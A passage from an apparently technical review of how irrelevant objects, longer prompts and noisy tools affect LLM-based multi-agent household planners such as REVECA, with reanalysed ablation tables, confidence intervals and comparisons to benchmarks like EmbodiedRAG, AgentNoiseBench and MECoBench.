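A small error in the gain could change this, because Alice can see the fork and is certain it is there. Suppose, with invented numbers and $\lambda = 1$, that a nearby fork has likelihood 1 and cost 0.02, and the model wrongly gives it a gain of 0.1. Its score is $1 \times 0.1 - 0.02 = 0.08$. Exploring a distant room has likelihood 0.3, gain 0.8 and cost 0.2, so its score is only $0.3 \times 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.04$, and Alice would go for the fork. Errors of this size are realistic. When four experts scored the same scenarios by hand on a five-point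 scale, their estimates of the gain differed from the model's by 1.1 points on average.

One result in the 2026 paper does concern irrelevant input, though from old messages rather than objects. PCE agents normally remember the last three messages. When Seo and colleagues raised this to four, the average rose from 42.8 steps to 49.7, which they attributed to irrelevant context and longer prompts. But the average also rose, to 49.5, when they lowered the number to two. Three messages may be the best number, or the 42.8 may be partly luck. One extra message added about seven steps, close to the number that 20 dummies added for REVECA.

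### Human partners

Both designs are meant to work with people as well as with other agents. Seo and colleagues tested both with human partners, but only in the original C-WAH homes, without dummy objects.

For the AAAI paper, twelve people with an average age of about 24 worked with four kinds of agent: REVECA, CoELA, a REVECA agent that always asked before acting, and one that never communicated. Each person had the same observations and actions as an agent and completed five sub-goals with each kind. They then rated the agent from 1 to 7 on whether it responded to their intentions, whether the interaction was useful, whether it was efficient and whether they trusted it. Seo and colleagues left out the first two questions for the silent agent.

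REVECA had the highest average on every question. Its lead was statistically significant in every comparison except the one with the always-asking agent on responding to people's intentions. The participants complained that CoELA often sent status reports and plans instead of answering their questions. They also found the always-asking agent's constant questions disruptive, and many of these had little to do with what the participants were doing.

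Dummy objects could make a REVECA agent more like that always-asking agent. If it wrongly decides to fetch a fork, it may first ask its partner about the fork. Between two simulated agents, this wastes a step or two. A human partner might also lose patience or trust the agent less, which the step count wouldn't measure.

People may also have to wait longer in a cluttered home. On GPT-4o mini, REVECA took 8.1 seconds to plan and 6.2 seconds to check a plan, plus the time to label new objects. Without step-by-step reasoning, planning and checking each took under a second, but the team needed 48.9 steps instead of 44.2 in the clean homes.

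Results from two simulated agents may not carry over to teams of a person and an agent. In the 2026 user study, which also had twelve participants, a person and a PCE agent needed 72.4 steps on average, while two PCE agents needed 42.8 in the main experiment. When the person instead worked with an agent that had to send a message before every physical action, the average rose to 114.3. A person who can see that a fork is useless might correct the agent and reduce the time lost to clutter, or might lose more time answering its questions.

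## Removing parts of the agent with and without clutter

Seo and colleagues ran ablations to find out which parts of REVECA help in a cluttered home. An ablation removes or changes one part of an agent and leaves the rest as it was. They tested twelve altered versions on the ten original C-WAH episodes, and again with 20 dummy objects added.

### Results with GPT-4o mini

The full agent uses four relevance labels and puts the top three entries from its memory into the planning prompt. Every other row in this table shows the agent with one change. The step counts come from the AAAI version of the paper, and the last column is calculated from them.

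| Version of REVECA | Steps, clean | Steps, 20 dummies | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 44.2 | 53.4 | 9.2 (21%) |
| No relevance labels | 46.2 | 82.1 | 35.9 (78%) |
| Whole memory in the prompt | 53.7 | 88.9 | 35.2 (66%) |
| No relative proximity | 71.6 | 74.4 | 2.8 (4%) |
| No information about the partner | 48.8 | 65.0 | 16.2 (33%) |
| No step-by-step reasoning | 48.9 | 63.9 | 15.0 (31%) |
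| No check for false plans | 45.8 | 54.6 | 8.8 (19%) |
| Forced sharing before every action | 45.5 | 52.1 | 6.6 (15%) |
| One entry in the prompt | 45.2 | 57.2 | 12.0 (27%) |
| Two entries in the prompt | 45.6 | 63.6 | 18.0 (39%) |
| Four entries in the prompt | 47.4 | 53.5 | 6.1 (13%) |
| Three relevance labels | 47.2 | 68.3 | 21.1 (45%) |
| Five relevance labels | 54.9 | 76.9 | 22.0 (40%) |

Removing the relevance labels adds only 2.0 steps in the clean homes, but 28.7 steps with 20 dummies. Without the labels, the agent falls back on a greedy search that favours the closest objects. Seo and colleagues think this works in the clean homes because those homes contain relatively few objects.

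A small calculation shows how nearest-first ranking can fail. Suppose Alice's memory holds 10 useful entries and 20 dummies, all equally likely to be near her, and the three nearest go into the prompt. The chance that all three are dummies is

$$\frac{20}{30} \times \frac{19}{29} \times \frac{18}{28} \approx 0.28.$$

In more than a quarter of such situations, the planner would have no useful option. With 10 dummies the chance is about 11%, and with none it is zero.

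Putting the whole memory into the prompt avoids this problem because the useful entries are always there, but it slowed the team about as much. If Seo and colleagues kept their usual prompt, which prints a relevance label beside each option, the language model received every label and still chose badly. GPT-4o mini apparently needed both the labels and a short list, since the team took 88.9 steps with labels but no short list, 82.1 with a distance-based ranking but no labels, and 53.4 with the full agent, which uses the labels to shorten the list.

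The whole-memory result also supports Seo and colleagues' explanation that CoELA declines because its text memory grows too long. It isn't proof, since the altered agent is still REVECA in every other respect. A more direct test would be to give CoELA a relevance filter and see whether its losses shrink.

In both versions, the agents spent the extra time mostly on walking. The version without labels covered 29.7 more metres in its 35.9 extra steps, or 0.83 metres per extra step, and the whole-memory version covered 0.88. The full agent covered 0.87 metres per step in a clean home. As with the full agent, these averages don't explain why the agents walked further.

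Outdated information seems to be a smaller problem. In the forced-sharing version, each agent broadcasts what it perceives before every action, so neither makes false plans, but twenty dummies still added 6.6 steps to that team's runs. Removing REVECA's check for false plans added only 1.6 steps in the clean homes and 1.2 in the cluttered ones.

### Why the percentage loss can mislead

The version without relative proximity was the most robust by percentage loss, since dummies slowed it by only 4%, but it was also the slowest version in the clean homes, at 71.6 steps. In the cluttered homes it needed 21.0 more steps than the full agent, even though the full agent's percentage loss was five times as large.

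Relative proximity indicates whether an agent or its partner is closer to an object. Seo and colleagues argue that without it, an agent fails to allow for its partner's movements and the team's routes become inefficient. A team that already sends both agents to the same room may show a smaller percentage loss when dummies are added, just as an agent that stood still until the step limit would show none.

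The percentage loss also depends on the agent's clean score. The full agent's 9.2 extra steps are 21% of 44.2, but they would be 13% of 71.6. An improvement that saves the same number of steps in both kinds of home therefore raises the percentage loss, even though the agent is faster in both. Researchers have to report the clean and noisy scores along with the loss so that readers can tell a robust agent from a uniformly slow one.

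### The earlier results with GPT-3.5

In the first version of the paper, removing the relevance labels made the team faster in the clean homes and much slower in the cluttered ones. Three rows allow a comparison between the two versions:

| Version of REVECA | GPT-3.5, clean | GPT-3.5, 20 dummies | GPT-4o mini, clean | GPT-4o mini, 20 dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 48.9 | 63.6 | 44.2 | 53.4 |
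| No relevance labels | 43.8 | 95.3 | 46.2 | 82.1 |
| Five relevance labels | 54.9 | 76.9 | 54.9 | 76.9 |

With GPT-3.5, removing the labels reduced the step count by 5.1 in the clean homes. The two runs of CoELA on GPT-4o mini also differed by 5.1 steps, so the reduction may be due to chance. In the cluttered homes, removing the labels added 31.7 steps, close to the 28.7 added with GPT-4o mini.

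The bottom row lists GPT-3.5 as the model in the first version and GPT-4o mini in the published version, but both versions give the same step counts for five labels and the same distances. Two separate sets of runs would almost never produce four matching averages, so the numbers were most likely left over from the first version. GPT-4o mini came out in July 2024, two months after that version, so the numbers can't originally have come from that model.

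In the cluttered homes, a fifth label adds 23.5 steps compared with the full agent on GPT-4o mini, nearly as many as having no labels, but 13.3 compared with the full agent on GPT-3.5. The GPT-3.5 comparison is probably the correct one, and the published row shouldn't count as evidence about GPT-4o mini.

### Does clutter reveal the value of the labels, or was the test made for them?

These results may mean that tests in clean homes understate the value of a relevance filter, which can't save many steps when there is little to filter out. If so, the clean ablation is misleading, and a designer who trusted the GPT-3.5 figures would have removed the component that mattered most in a cluttered home.

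This is a reason to be cautious about other ablations that use only clean homes. In 2026, Seo and colleagues ablated PCE in the original C-WAH homes, where removing the composer added 4.1 steps and removing the evaluator added 4.6. The evaluator should reject a useless fork, so it could be much more valuable with dummies.

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case. Its agents store beliefs about the home and their partner in a structured form. Writing these beliefs as ordinary sentences instead raised the average on C-WAH from 52 to 55 steps, which the paper attributes to redundant information in the text. A home with 20 extra objects would probably produce more redundant text, but the ablation doesn't cover that condition.

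Noisy-C-WAH may suit REVECA because the same people designed both. The relevance prompt is used to judge whether an object is needed for the goal, and a dummy is by definition an object that isn't. The designers also chose how many dummies to add, which largely determines how valuable the labels look. On GPT-4o mini, the labels save 2.0 steps with no dummies and 28.7 with 20.

Replacing the labels with a ranking by distance alone is a weak baseline in a home full of irrelevant objects, because the ranking ignores the goal. A stronger baseline, which the ablations don't include, would be a few lines of code that keep only rooms, containers and any object named in the goal. Because the simulator supplies exact names, this rule would drop every fork from a cupcake chore. If it did as well as the labels, that would show that an agent needs some filter that takes account of the goal, and that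 a language model's judgement of relevance adds nothing in this test.

Seo and colleagues report that the agent performed best with three entries and four labels. If they chose those settings using these same ten episodes, the full agent has an advantage over its altered versions that might disappear in new homes.

Both interpretations can be right. The labels probably help GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini when a home holds many objects that are easy to recognize as irrelevant. The results are much weaker evidence that REVECA copes with clutter in general. Harder dummies would test that better, such as pancakes when the goal requires a poundcake, or spare cupcakes after the team has delivered enough. So would homes that another research group had filled with objects.

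### What happened to the messages

Only the first version of the paper reports how much the agents communicated. With GPT-3.5, the full REVECA team used 6.9 communication steps per episode in the clean homes and 8.8 with 20 dummies. The average message grew from about 80 characters to 103.

Communication steps rose by 28% and episode length by 30%, so the agents sent messages at almost the same rate in both conditions, about 0.14 per simulation step. Communication accounts for only 1.9 of the 14.7 extra steps, so most of the slowdown came from something else. The 2026 rerun on GPT-4o mini gives a similar rate for clean homes, with 6.0 messages in 46.8 steps.

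Dummies may have changed the conversation even though the message rate stayed steady. The opening messages and the announcements of finished sub-goals should stay the same when dummies are added, because the goals are the same. If so, the extra 1.9 messages per episode are mostly questions and answers about possible false plans, equivalent to roughly one more question and its reply.

That could be a large relative increase. If a typical episode has two opening messages and four announcements, that leaves 0.9 questions and answers in a clean home and 2.8 in a cluttered one, about three times as many. The split is a guess, since it depends on how Seo and colleagues counted simultaneous messages, but it shows how the average rate can stay constant while what the agents talk about changes.

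The messages may be longer because they mention dummies. In the published templates, an agent that answers a question also lists what it is holding and an object it saw earlier, so its answer could include dummies. The language model may also have added polite phrases when it reworded the messages. In C-WAH, a message takes one step whatever its length, so longer messages can slow the team only indirectly, by affecting what the partner remembers and plans.

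None of these figures show whether a message was useful. In the 2026 paper, Seo and colleagues treat the number of messages as a description rather than a score because some exchanges waste time and others prevent false plans. For example, a question about a fork wastes a step, but one about a cupcake may save a trip across the home.

### How much ten episodes can show

Neither ablation table has error bars, and each average comes from only ten episodes. The results for different prompt lengths suggest that the averages are noisy. In the cluttered homes, the agents took an average of 57.2, 63.6, 53.4 and 53.5 steps with one, two, three and four prompt entries, respectively. There is no obvious reason why two entries should be worse than both one and three. Random variation in the averages, with a standard deviation of about five steps, could produce this pattern even if all four settings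 were equally good.

A rough confidence interval helps to separate the large effects from the small ones. For each episode, a researcher subtracts one version's steps from the other's, then averages the ten differences to get $\bar d$. Seo and colleagues don't give the results per episode, so the standard deviation of these differences has to be an assumption. With 15 steps, the 95% interval is

$$\bar d \pm 2.26 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt{10}} \approx \bar d \pm 10.7.$$

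The factor 2.26 comes from the $t$ distribution for ten observations. These are the resulting intervals for the main comparisons:

| Comparison | Extra steps | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 20 dummies, full agent, GPT-4o mini | 9.2 | −1.5 to 19.9 |
| Removing labels, clean, GPT-4o mini | 2.0 | −8.7 to 12.7 |
| Removing labels, 20 dummies, GPT-4o mini | 28.7 | 18.0 to 39.4 |
| Removing labels, clean, GPT-3.5 | −5.1 | −15.8 to 5.6 |
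| Removing labels, 20 dummies, GPT-3.5 | 31.7 | 21.0 to 42.4 |
| Removing proximity, clean, GPT-4o mini | 27.4 | 16.7 to 38.1 |
| Removing proximity, 20 dummies, GPT-4o mini | 21.0 | 10.3 to 31.7 |

The effects of the labels and relative proximity are well outside this range of uncertainty, but the apparent benefit of removing the labels in clean homes is not. The full agent's loss from 20 dummies is also uncertain by itself. If we leave out the doubtful five-label row, the other eleven versions on GPT-4o mini slowed down too, which makes a real effect more likely. These eleven results are not independent, because the versions share the same ten episodes and perhaps the same unlucky placement of dummies.

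Wang and colleagues ran each agent on C-WAH three times, so their results offer a check on the assumed 15 steps. CoELA on GPT-4o averaged 60.5 steps, with a standard deviation of 2.3 between runs. For the separate chores, each an average of two episodes, the standard deviation was between 2.8 and 9.6 steps. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 9 steps for a single episode and about 13 for the difference between two runs of the same episode. Clutter or a missing component will also affect some homes more than others, which adds variation, so 15 is a reasonable guess but may be too low.

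A few extreme episodes would make the interval unreliable. A team that never finishes reaches the limit of 250 steps. If one episode in ten reached that limit and the other nine averaged 53.4 steps, the average would be 73.1. The 28.7-step loss without labels could come from a moderate slowdown in every episode or from one or two episodes in which the agents got stuck. With one stuck episode, the standard deviation could be near 60 steps, and the interval would include zero. The similar result with GPT-3.5 makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same episode could have been hard for both models.

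Reporting the ten results for each version would settle this without new experiments. More episodes would help measure the small effects. Measuring a difference to within five steps would take about 37 episodes, again assuming a standard deviation of 15.

Some newer benchmarks do report the variation between runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) tests teams of language-model agents on long tasks. In an ablation on 35 tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, removing design components lowered the success rate by up to 25 percentage points. Repeated runs gave a success rate of 54.3% every time, with standard deviations of 2.07 in the number of rounds and 0.18 in the number of chat messages. Run-to-run variation is therefore unlikely to explain a 25-point drop.

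### The computing time that steps leave out

The relevance labels shorten the chore only if they save more time than the language model spends producing them. If each label takes the 5.32 seconds that Seo and colleagues measured, labelling 20 dummies in sequence takes 106 seconds. The 28.7 steps saved would therefore make up for the labelling time only if each step takes more than 3.7 seconds.

The agent must also label the ordinary contents of the home. If these add 40 entries, labelling all 60 takes 319 seconds, so in a cluttered home the labels save time only if a step lasts more than 11 seconds. In a clean home, labelling the 40 entries takes 213 seconds and saves 2.0 steps, so a step would have to last more than 106 seconds.

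These thresholds are probably too high, because a shorter episode also needs fewer plans, and planning and checking together take about 14 seconds. An agent could also cut the waiting time by sending many relevance prompts at once, since no label depends on another, but this would not reduce the tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes). In Seo and colleagues' 2026 comparison in clean homes, REVECA used about 46,300 tokens per episode on GPT-4o mini and CoELA used about 55,500, so the full design can process less text overall when it finishes sooner.

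Removing step-by-step reasoning involves the same trade-off. It saves most of the 14 seconds of planning and checking, but adds 10.5 steps in a home with 20 dummies and 4.7 in a clean one. Whether the agent finishes sooner without it depends on how long a robot takes to move, which the simulator's step count doesn't measure.

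## Distractors in other planning tests and in language-model input

Adding 20 dummy objects raised the step count much more when REVECA's prompt included its whole memory, but a longer prompt affects the final step count through many decisions. Other researchers have tested parts of this process separately by adding useless entries to a planner's object list, the text a language model reads or a catalogue of software tools.

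### Object lists with entries for things that don't exist

Booker, Byrd and colleagues (2024), in *EmbodiedRAG*, gave a simulated one-armed robot 40 kitchen tasks. Half were easy, such as putting a tomato on a plate, and half were hard, such as cooking an egg. They then added 290 or 1,135 objects that weren't in the kitchen to the robot's object list.

A list entry with no matching object can't block a path or fill a shelf, so any drop in performance comes from how the agent handles the list. Noisy-C-WAH can't guarantee this. However, an attempt to fetch a fork that doesn't exist must fail, whereas the robot can pick up a real one, so in that respect the added entries are closer to sensor noise than to dummy objects.

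Booker and colleagues compared four agents:

- ReAct alternates between reasoning and acting, and sees the object list only when it asks for it.
- Full-Mem gets the complete list at every step.
- EmbodiedRAG gets a short selection from the list and can ask for the rest.
- EmbodiedRAG-strict gets only the selection.

The agents ran on GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B. As the number of false entries grew, EmbodiedRAG-strict kept its success rate, planning time and token use steady, while the other three agents got worse on at least some of these measures. With GPT-4o mini and 1,135 false entries, an average of 15 of the 40 tasks stopped because the input exceeded the model's limit.

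A list of names can reach that limit because an agent's prompt also contains its earlier observations. If each name takes four tokens, one copy of the 1,135 false entries takes 4,540 tokens. An agent that receives a new copy at every step and keeps the old ones would pass 128,000 tokens at step 29.

EmbodiedRAG-strict avoids this because its language model suggests what to look for before receiving any information about the kitchen. For the egg task, it might suggest an egg, a pan and a source of heat. The software converts these names and those in the object list into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together for words with similar meanings. It then retrieves the closest matches, up to a fixed number and above a minimum similarity. A false entry for a towel would match none of the suggestions, so the planner would not receive it.

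This filter also needs no language-model call for each entry. At REVECA's measured speed, labelling 1,135 entries one by one would take over 100 minutes. But the filter relies on names, so a false entry for a saucepan would probably pass when the task needs a pan. The result therefore depends on which false objects the researchers chose.

In a second test, Booker and colleagues made the object descriptions longer by giving up to 28 attributes for each object, such as its temperature and whether it can break. They also added a version of EmbodiedRAG-strict that retrieves more objects when the planner's reasoning mentions a need for them. Each agent made 120 attempts with GPT-4o mini:

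| Agent | Success rate | Seconds per planning step | Cumulative tokens for the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.5% | 2.1 | 1.11 million |
| Full-Mem | 6.6% | 3.1 | 1.30 million (2.52 million estimated without the input limit) |
| EmbodiedRAG | 9.2% | 2.1 | 0.76 million |
| EmbodiedRAG-strict | 13.3% | 1.8 | 0.42 million |
| EmbodiedRAG with feedback | 15.0% | 3.5 | 0.50 million |

Filtering saved tokens, but its effect on success is less certain. EmbodiedRAG-strict used 62% fewer tokens than ReAct and completed 16 tasks to ReAct's 15. The ordinary EmbodiedRAG agent requested the full scene 48 times and completed only 11 tasks, so access to it didn't help. The feedback version completed the most tasks, 18, but took about twice as long per step as the strict version.

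Booker and colleagues also ran a small trial on a real four-legged robot with Llama 3.1 8B. In a small area, Full-Mem averaged 4.5 steps before failing, but it averaged only one after the robot had mapped a large lab and office. EmbodiedRAG-strict averaged 4 steps in the small area and 5.25 in the larger one.

### Extra containers in TDW-MAT

*Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration* divides the TDW-MAT tasks into a low-capacity group, with two containers per home, and a high-capacity group, with five. The extra containers are meant to make the tasks easier, since agents can use these baskets or trays to carry several targets at once. The paper doesn't describe adding any irrelevant objects.

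It compares CoELA and CaPo with its own design, CoBel-World, in which each agent predicts what its partner knows and intends. These are the averages over three runs:

| Team | Transport rate, 2 containers | Transport rate, 5 containers | Message tokens, 2 containers | Message tokens, 5 containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoELA, GPT-4o | 78.3% | 83.1% | 2,578 | 2,445 |
| CaPo, GPT-4o | 77.5% | 81.4% | 4,262 | 4,602 |
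| CoBel-World, GPT-4o | 83.6% | 86.7% | 885 | 916 |
| CoELA, DeepSeek V3.2 | 60.6% | 65.3% | 3,038 | 2,963 |
| CaPo, DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.7% | 59.4% | 6,867 | 7,236 |
| CoBel-World, DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.1% | 76.9% | 713 | 569 |

Five of the six teams delivered more with five containers. CoBel-World on DeepSeek V3.2 delivered 4.2 points less, perhaps because its agents spent time fetching containers they didn't need. But the two groups contain different episodes, so the layout of the homes could also explain the drop. Replacing three containers in the five-container homes with useless objects could separate the effect of carrying capacity from that of clutter, because capacity would fall while the number of objects stayed the same.

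In most teams, the number of containers had little effect on communication, but the agent design had a large effect. With GPT-4o, CoBel-World used roughly a third as many message tokens as CoELA. Its agents send a message when they predict a conflict, such as both planning to search the same room. In a cluttered home, agents following this rule should be less likely to report forks, unless they wrongly expect a partner to want one.

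### Irrelevant text and longer text

A dummy object reaches a language model as extra text, so tests that add irrelevant text matter here even when they aren't set in a home. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models as software agents that talk to a simulated user, call tools or search for answers. It added ten kinds of noise, five to the user's messages and five to the tools' replies. Each set includes redundant information, which is irrelevant context in a user's message or low-value content in a tool's reply.

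Redundant replies did relatively little harm, while failed tool calls were the most harmful kind of tool noise, lowering the average score to 0.31. Wang and colleagues infer that agents can still filter out some useless content. A true but useless report about a fork should therefore do less harm than losing sight of the cupcake.

Redundant text makes the input both longer and less relevant, and either change could lower a score. Two earlier experiments approached these causes separately. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added irrelevant information to arithmetic problems. *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) lengthened the text around an unchanged reasoning task. Both used models that are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform, but their designs are still useful.

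An experiment on a household planner could combine the two designs. Suppose a prompt lists 40 objects at 25 tokens each. Adding 20 forks makes the list 500 tokens longer. Repeating 20 of the original entries, with the same object numbers, adds the same length but no new objects. If the planner chooses worse with the forks than with the repeats, the irrelevant objects are doing harm beyond the length they add. If it does equally badly with both, length is the more likely cause.

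The researcher should also keep the cupcake at the same place in the list. Booker and colleagues cite evidence that language models give more weight to the beginning and end of their input. Adding twenty forks at the end could move the cupcake from the end of the list to the middle, which would hurt the planner even if neither the length of the list nor the irrelevance of the forks did.

In the test with 1,135 false entries, tasks that hit the input limit stopped because of length alone, but the test can't show how much of the remaining loss came from length, position or the false objects themselves.

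### Noisy users and tools

Most of the noise in AgentNoiseBench is more harmful than a dummy object. Besides redundant information, the tools may return errors, incomplete data, false facts or misleading content. These are the average success rates on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, for five of the models:

| Model | Clean | Noisy user | Noisy tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
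| GPT-5.2, thinking | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Noise lowered accuracy by an average of 20.8% across all the tests. The best model in the clean condition wasn't the best with noisy tools, so here too a clean score doesn't reliably predict robustness.

The 20.8% probably overstates the effect of ordinary clutter. Wang and colleagues tuned the instructions for their noise generator to lower a strong agent's score as much as possible while keeping the tasks solvable, whereas dummy objects in a home usually just happen to be irrelevant to the task. A good dummy-object test also keeps tasks solvable, but this doesn't guarantee that the best plan takes no longer than before.

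In most scenarios, thinking models lost a larger share of their scores than models that answer directly. Wang and colleagues found that thinking models often treated noise as an important clue and built an elaborate explanation around it. In a mild example of this, REVECA's model labeled a fork "low" instead of "none". Yet REVECA took fewer steps in both kinds of home when its model reasoned step by step. Such reasoning may therefore help an agent compare a short list of sensible options but mislead it about a strange one.

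In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with noise to try to make them more robust. They trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. At most half of the practice attempts contained noise. The training program added more noise and made it harder to handle whenever the gap between clean and noisy success rates fell below five percentage points.

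These are the average success rates on food-delivery tasks:

| Model | Training | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 13.8% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Without noise | 21.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | With noise | 22.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 23.0% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | Without noise | 27.3% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | With noise | 29.0% | 28.8% |

Adding noise to the training raised the smaller model's score by 1.0 point on clean tasks and 5.5 points on noisy ones. REVECA's relevance labels likewise helped mainly in the noisy condition. The mix of noisy and clean practice attempts also mattered. When Chen and colleagues put noise into every attempt, the smaller model scored only 13.3% on the noisy tasks, barely better than with no training.

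Agents trained with noise also made fewer tool calls. On noisy retail tasks, the untrained Qwen3-8B made 13.9 calls per episode, almost twice its 7.1 in the clean condition. Training with noise reduced the noisy figure to 11.4, while training without noise reduced it only to 13.7. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to fewer redundant interactions. It could also come from fewer retries after failed calls, which have no equivalent in tests that only add dummy objects, such as a fork on a counter.

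Training and testing used largely the same kinds of noise, so the gains may not carry over to new kinds. An agent trained with forks as dummy objects might learn to ignore only forks. A fair test would use dummy objects that never appeared in training.

### Tools that look useful

Software agents often have to choose from a large catalogue of tools, some of them plausible but useless. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has 327 retail tasks, each requiring at least five different tool calls, and a catalogue of 1,665 tools. A typical tool takes the names of a product and a store and returns the inventory status. The agent can't see the whole catalogue, so it searches for tools by describing what it has or what it needs.

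The catalogue contains 185 working tools and five noisy variants of each, or 925 noisy tools. A noisy variant has one of these faults:

- It is out of service and returns an error.
- It works only under conditions that the task doesn't meet.
- It returns an outdated value.
- It returns a value from the wrong field.
- It returns an estimate or preview instead of the final value.

There are five noisy tools for each working one, close to the four to seven dummies per target in Noisy-C-WAH. Like a dummy object, a noisy tool adds an option without removing a good one. A careful agent can reject it because its fault is stated in its description, just as an agent on C-WAH can reject a fork by name.

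A noisy tool stops resembling a dummy object such as a fork once the agent uses it. A fork takes up one hand until the agent puts it down, but an outdated value from a tool can corrupt every later step. A noisy tool also imitates a tool that the task may need, while a fork looks nothing like a cupcake. In this respect, a noisy tool is more like an empty juice carton labelled as empty. The closest software equivalent of a fork is a working tool that returns correct information the task doesn't require.

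With the noisy tools in the catalogue, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1% and GPT-5.4 51.9%. Liu and colleagues didn't report a condition without noisy tools, so these scores don't show how much the noisy tools hurt performance. Other measures reflect distraction more directly. Of the kinds of information Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained, 91.5% were relevant to the task, compared with 72.9% for GPT-5.4. The simulator rejected any call that reused a value from a noisy tool, and such calls made up 0.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts and 1.9% of GPT-5.4's.

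Many failures occurred because the agent chose badly among tools it had already found. In failed runs, the agent had retrieved a useful tool before 78.0% of the calls that made no progress. About three quarters of these calls went to recently retrieved tools, while the useful alternative was often older. Recency seems to have affected the agent's choices as distance did in the version of REVECA without relevance labels.

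Liu and colleagues also ran a harder condition in which they replaced tools on valid solution paths with faulty or irrelevant ones. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 11.4% when only the longest valid path remained. Unlike clutter, this change removes something useful and forces the agent to take a longer route. The household equivalent would be emptying the nearest cabinet of cupcakes, which would slow even a perfect team.

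For each of the four analysed models, at most 3% of the replacement tools it called had a visibly different function, and GPT-5.4 called none of these. Tools that silently returned false values misled the agents much more, and the agents reused those values in 42.2% of cases. Recent models may therefore have little trouble rejecting a fork during a cupcake chore, which is a further reason to use dummies that resemble the targets.

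### One decision at a time, and the missing partner

Tests on lists and tools can change the input without changing anything else. Booker and colleagues could add 1,135 entries, 57 times the maximum in Noisy-C-WAH, without having to fit objects into a kitchen. In PlanBench-XL, the researchers know which calls advance a valid solution, so they can find the first one that doesn't. A household episode is harder to analyse because a single wrong grab changes what both agents see and do afterwards, so two runs that differ at first by one object may soon differ in almost every respect.

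Except for the TDW-MAT comparison, these tests have no second agent searching the same space, so they don't cover false plans, duplicated trips or questions between partners. The simulated user in τ²-Bench comes closest to a partner, since the user can also call tools, and an irrelevant remark from the user resembles a message from Bob about a fork. But the agent serves the user, and the two don't divide up rooms or compete for the same objects.

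A researcher could test how a partner affects a single decision. They would save Alice's memory halfway through a C-WAH episode and ask the planner for her next action 100 times, with and without 20 forks in the memory. They would then repeat both conditions after adding a message in which Bob says he has found a fork. If the forks draw Alice away from the cupcake more often after his message, the increase measures how much a partner's true but useless report increases the distraction. Measuring how many extra steps the team takes because of the wrong choice would require running a full episode.

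## What run logs show about irrelevant objects and messages

The log of a full household task run records every action and message, so researchers can look for wasted work even if they never added a dummy object. They can find out which object an agent picked up, what its partner had just written, and whether a mistake was corrected, details that the step counts from Noisy-C-WAH don't include. To measure how much clutter affects performance, they still need to compare a clean condition with a noisy one.

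### Wrong grabs in MECoBench

*MECoBench* has 96 household tasks, each in two versions. In the parallel version, every agent can enter every room. In the sequential version, each agent has to stay in its own part of the home, so the agents must hand objects to each other. Teams have up to five agents, and the paper compares four ways of communicating:

- None: the agents send no messages.
- Broadcast: each agent can send one message to all the others before it acts.
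- Discussion: the agents write in turn and add another round if they haven't agreed.
- Leader: the others report to one agent, which assigns everyone's next action.

Messages don't use action steps. A parallel team has 60 steps, so two agents get 30 each. The agents see the home through camera images, but they start with a list of each target's appearance and possible locations.

The paper counts a wrong grab whenever an agent picks up an object irrelevant to the task. It doesn't give an overall average, but its figures for broadcast teams imply about 1.7 wrong grabs per parallel episode and 0.9 per sequential one. Those numbers are high for homes with no added dummies, given that the invented example with 20 dummies and a 2% filter error rate produced only 0.4 wrong grabs.

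The published examples mostly involve objects that resemble the target. One agent took a water glass instead of a wine glass, and another was holding milk when the goal required juice. In a third case, an agent mistook a bowl for the wine glass and announced that it had found the glass. Its partners stopped looking, and the task failed.

Some wrong grabs may come from the object-matching step rather than the agent's plan. The agent describes the object it wants, and a model with a separate prompt matches the description to an object in view. When the model is unsure, the prompt instructs it to pick the closest match rather than nothing. An agent that asks for a wine glass it can't see might therefore pick up a bowl.

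*MECoBench* also compares episodes in which an agent corrects its own or a partner's mistake with episodes that have no corrections. Using keyword rules, it found corrections in 16.9% of parallel episodes and 6.9% of sequential ones.

| | Parallel, with correction | Parallel, without | Sequential, with correction | Sequential, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong grabs per episode | 3.05 | 1.37 | 2.68 | 0.76 |
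| Success rate, all episodes | 67.3% | 74.1% | 29.8% | 41.1% |
| Success rate, episodes with a wrong grab | 61.1% | 66.2% | 26.9% | 21.1% |

Among episodes with the same number of wrong grabs, corrected episodes succeeded more often on average, by 2.4 percentage points in parallel tasks and 11.8 points in sequential ones. These averages use the same group weights for corrected and uncorrected episodes. Without the grouping, corrections appear to go with failure, because teams that make more mistakes have more to correct.

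The logs fit the idea that a partner can limit the damage from an irrelevant object, but the evidence is mixed. Among parallel episodes with exactly two wrong grabs, those with a partner's correction did 6.2 points worse than those without one. Better models may also both correct more and succeed more, and grouping episodes by the number of wrong grabs doesn't remove that difference between models.

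The analysis covers only teams that could exchange messages, so it can't show whether messages prevent or cause wrong grabs. Messages do improve overall success. Without them, the success rate of two agents on Gemma 4 31B fell from 83.3% to 71.9% in parallel tasks and from 82.3% to 17.7% in sequential ones, where they have to arrange handovers.

### More targets are not more dummies

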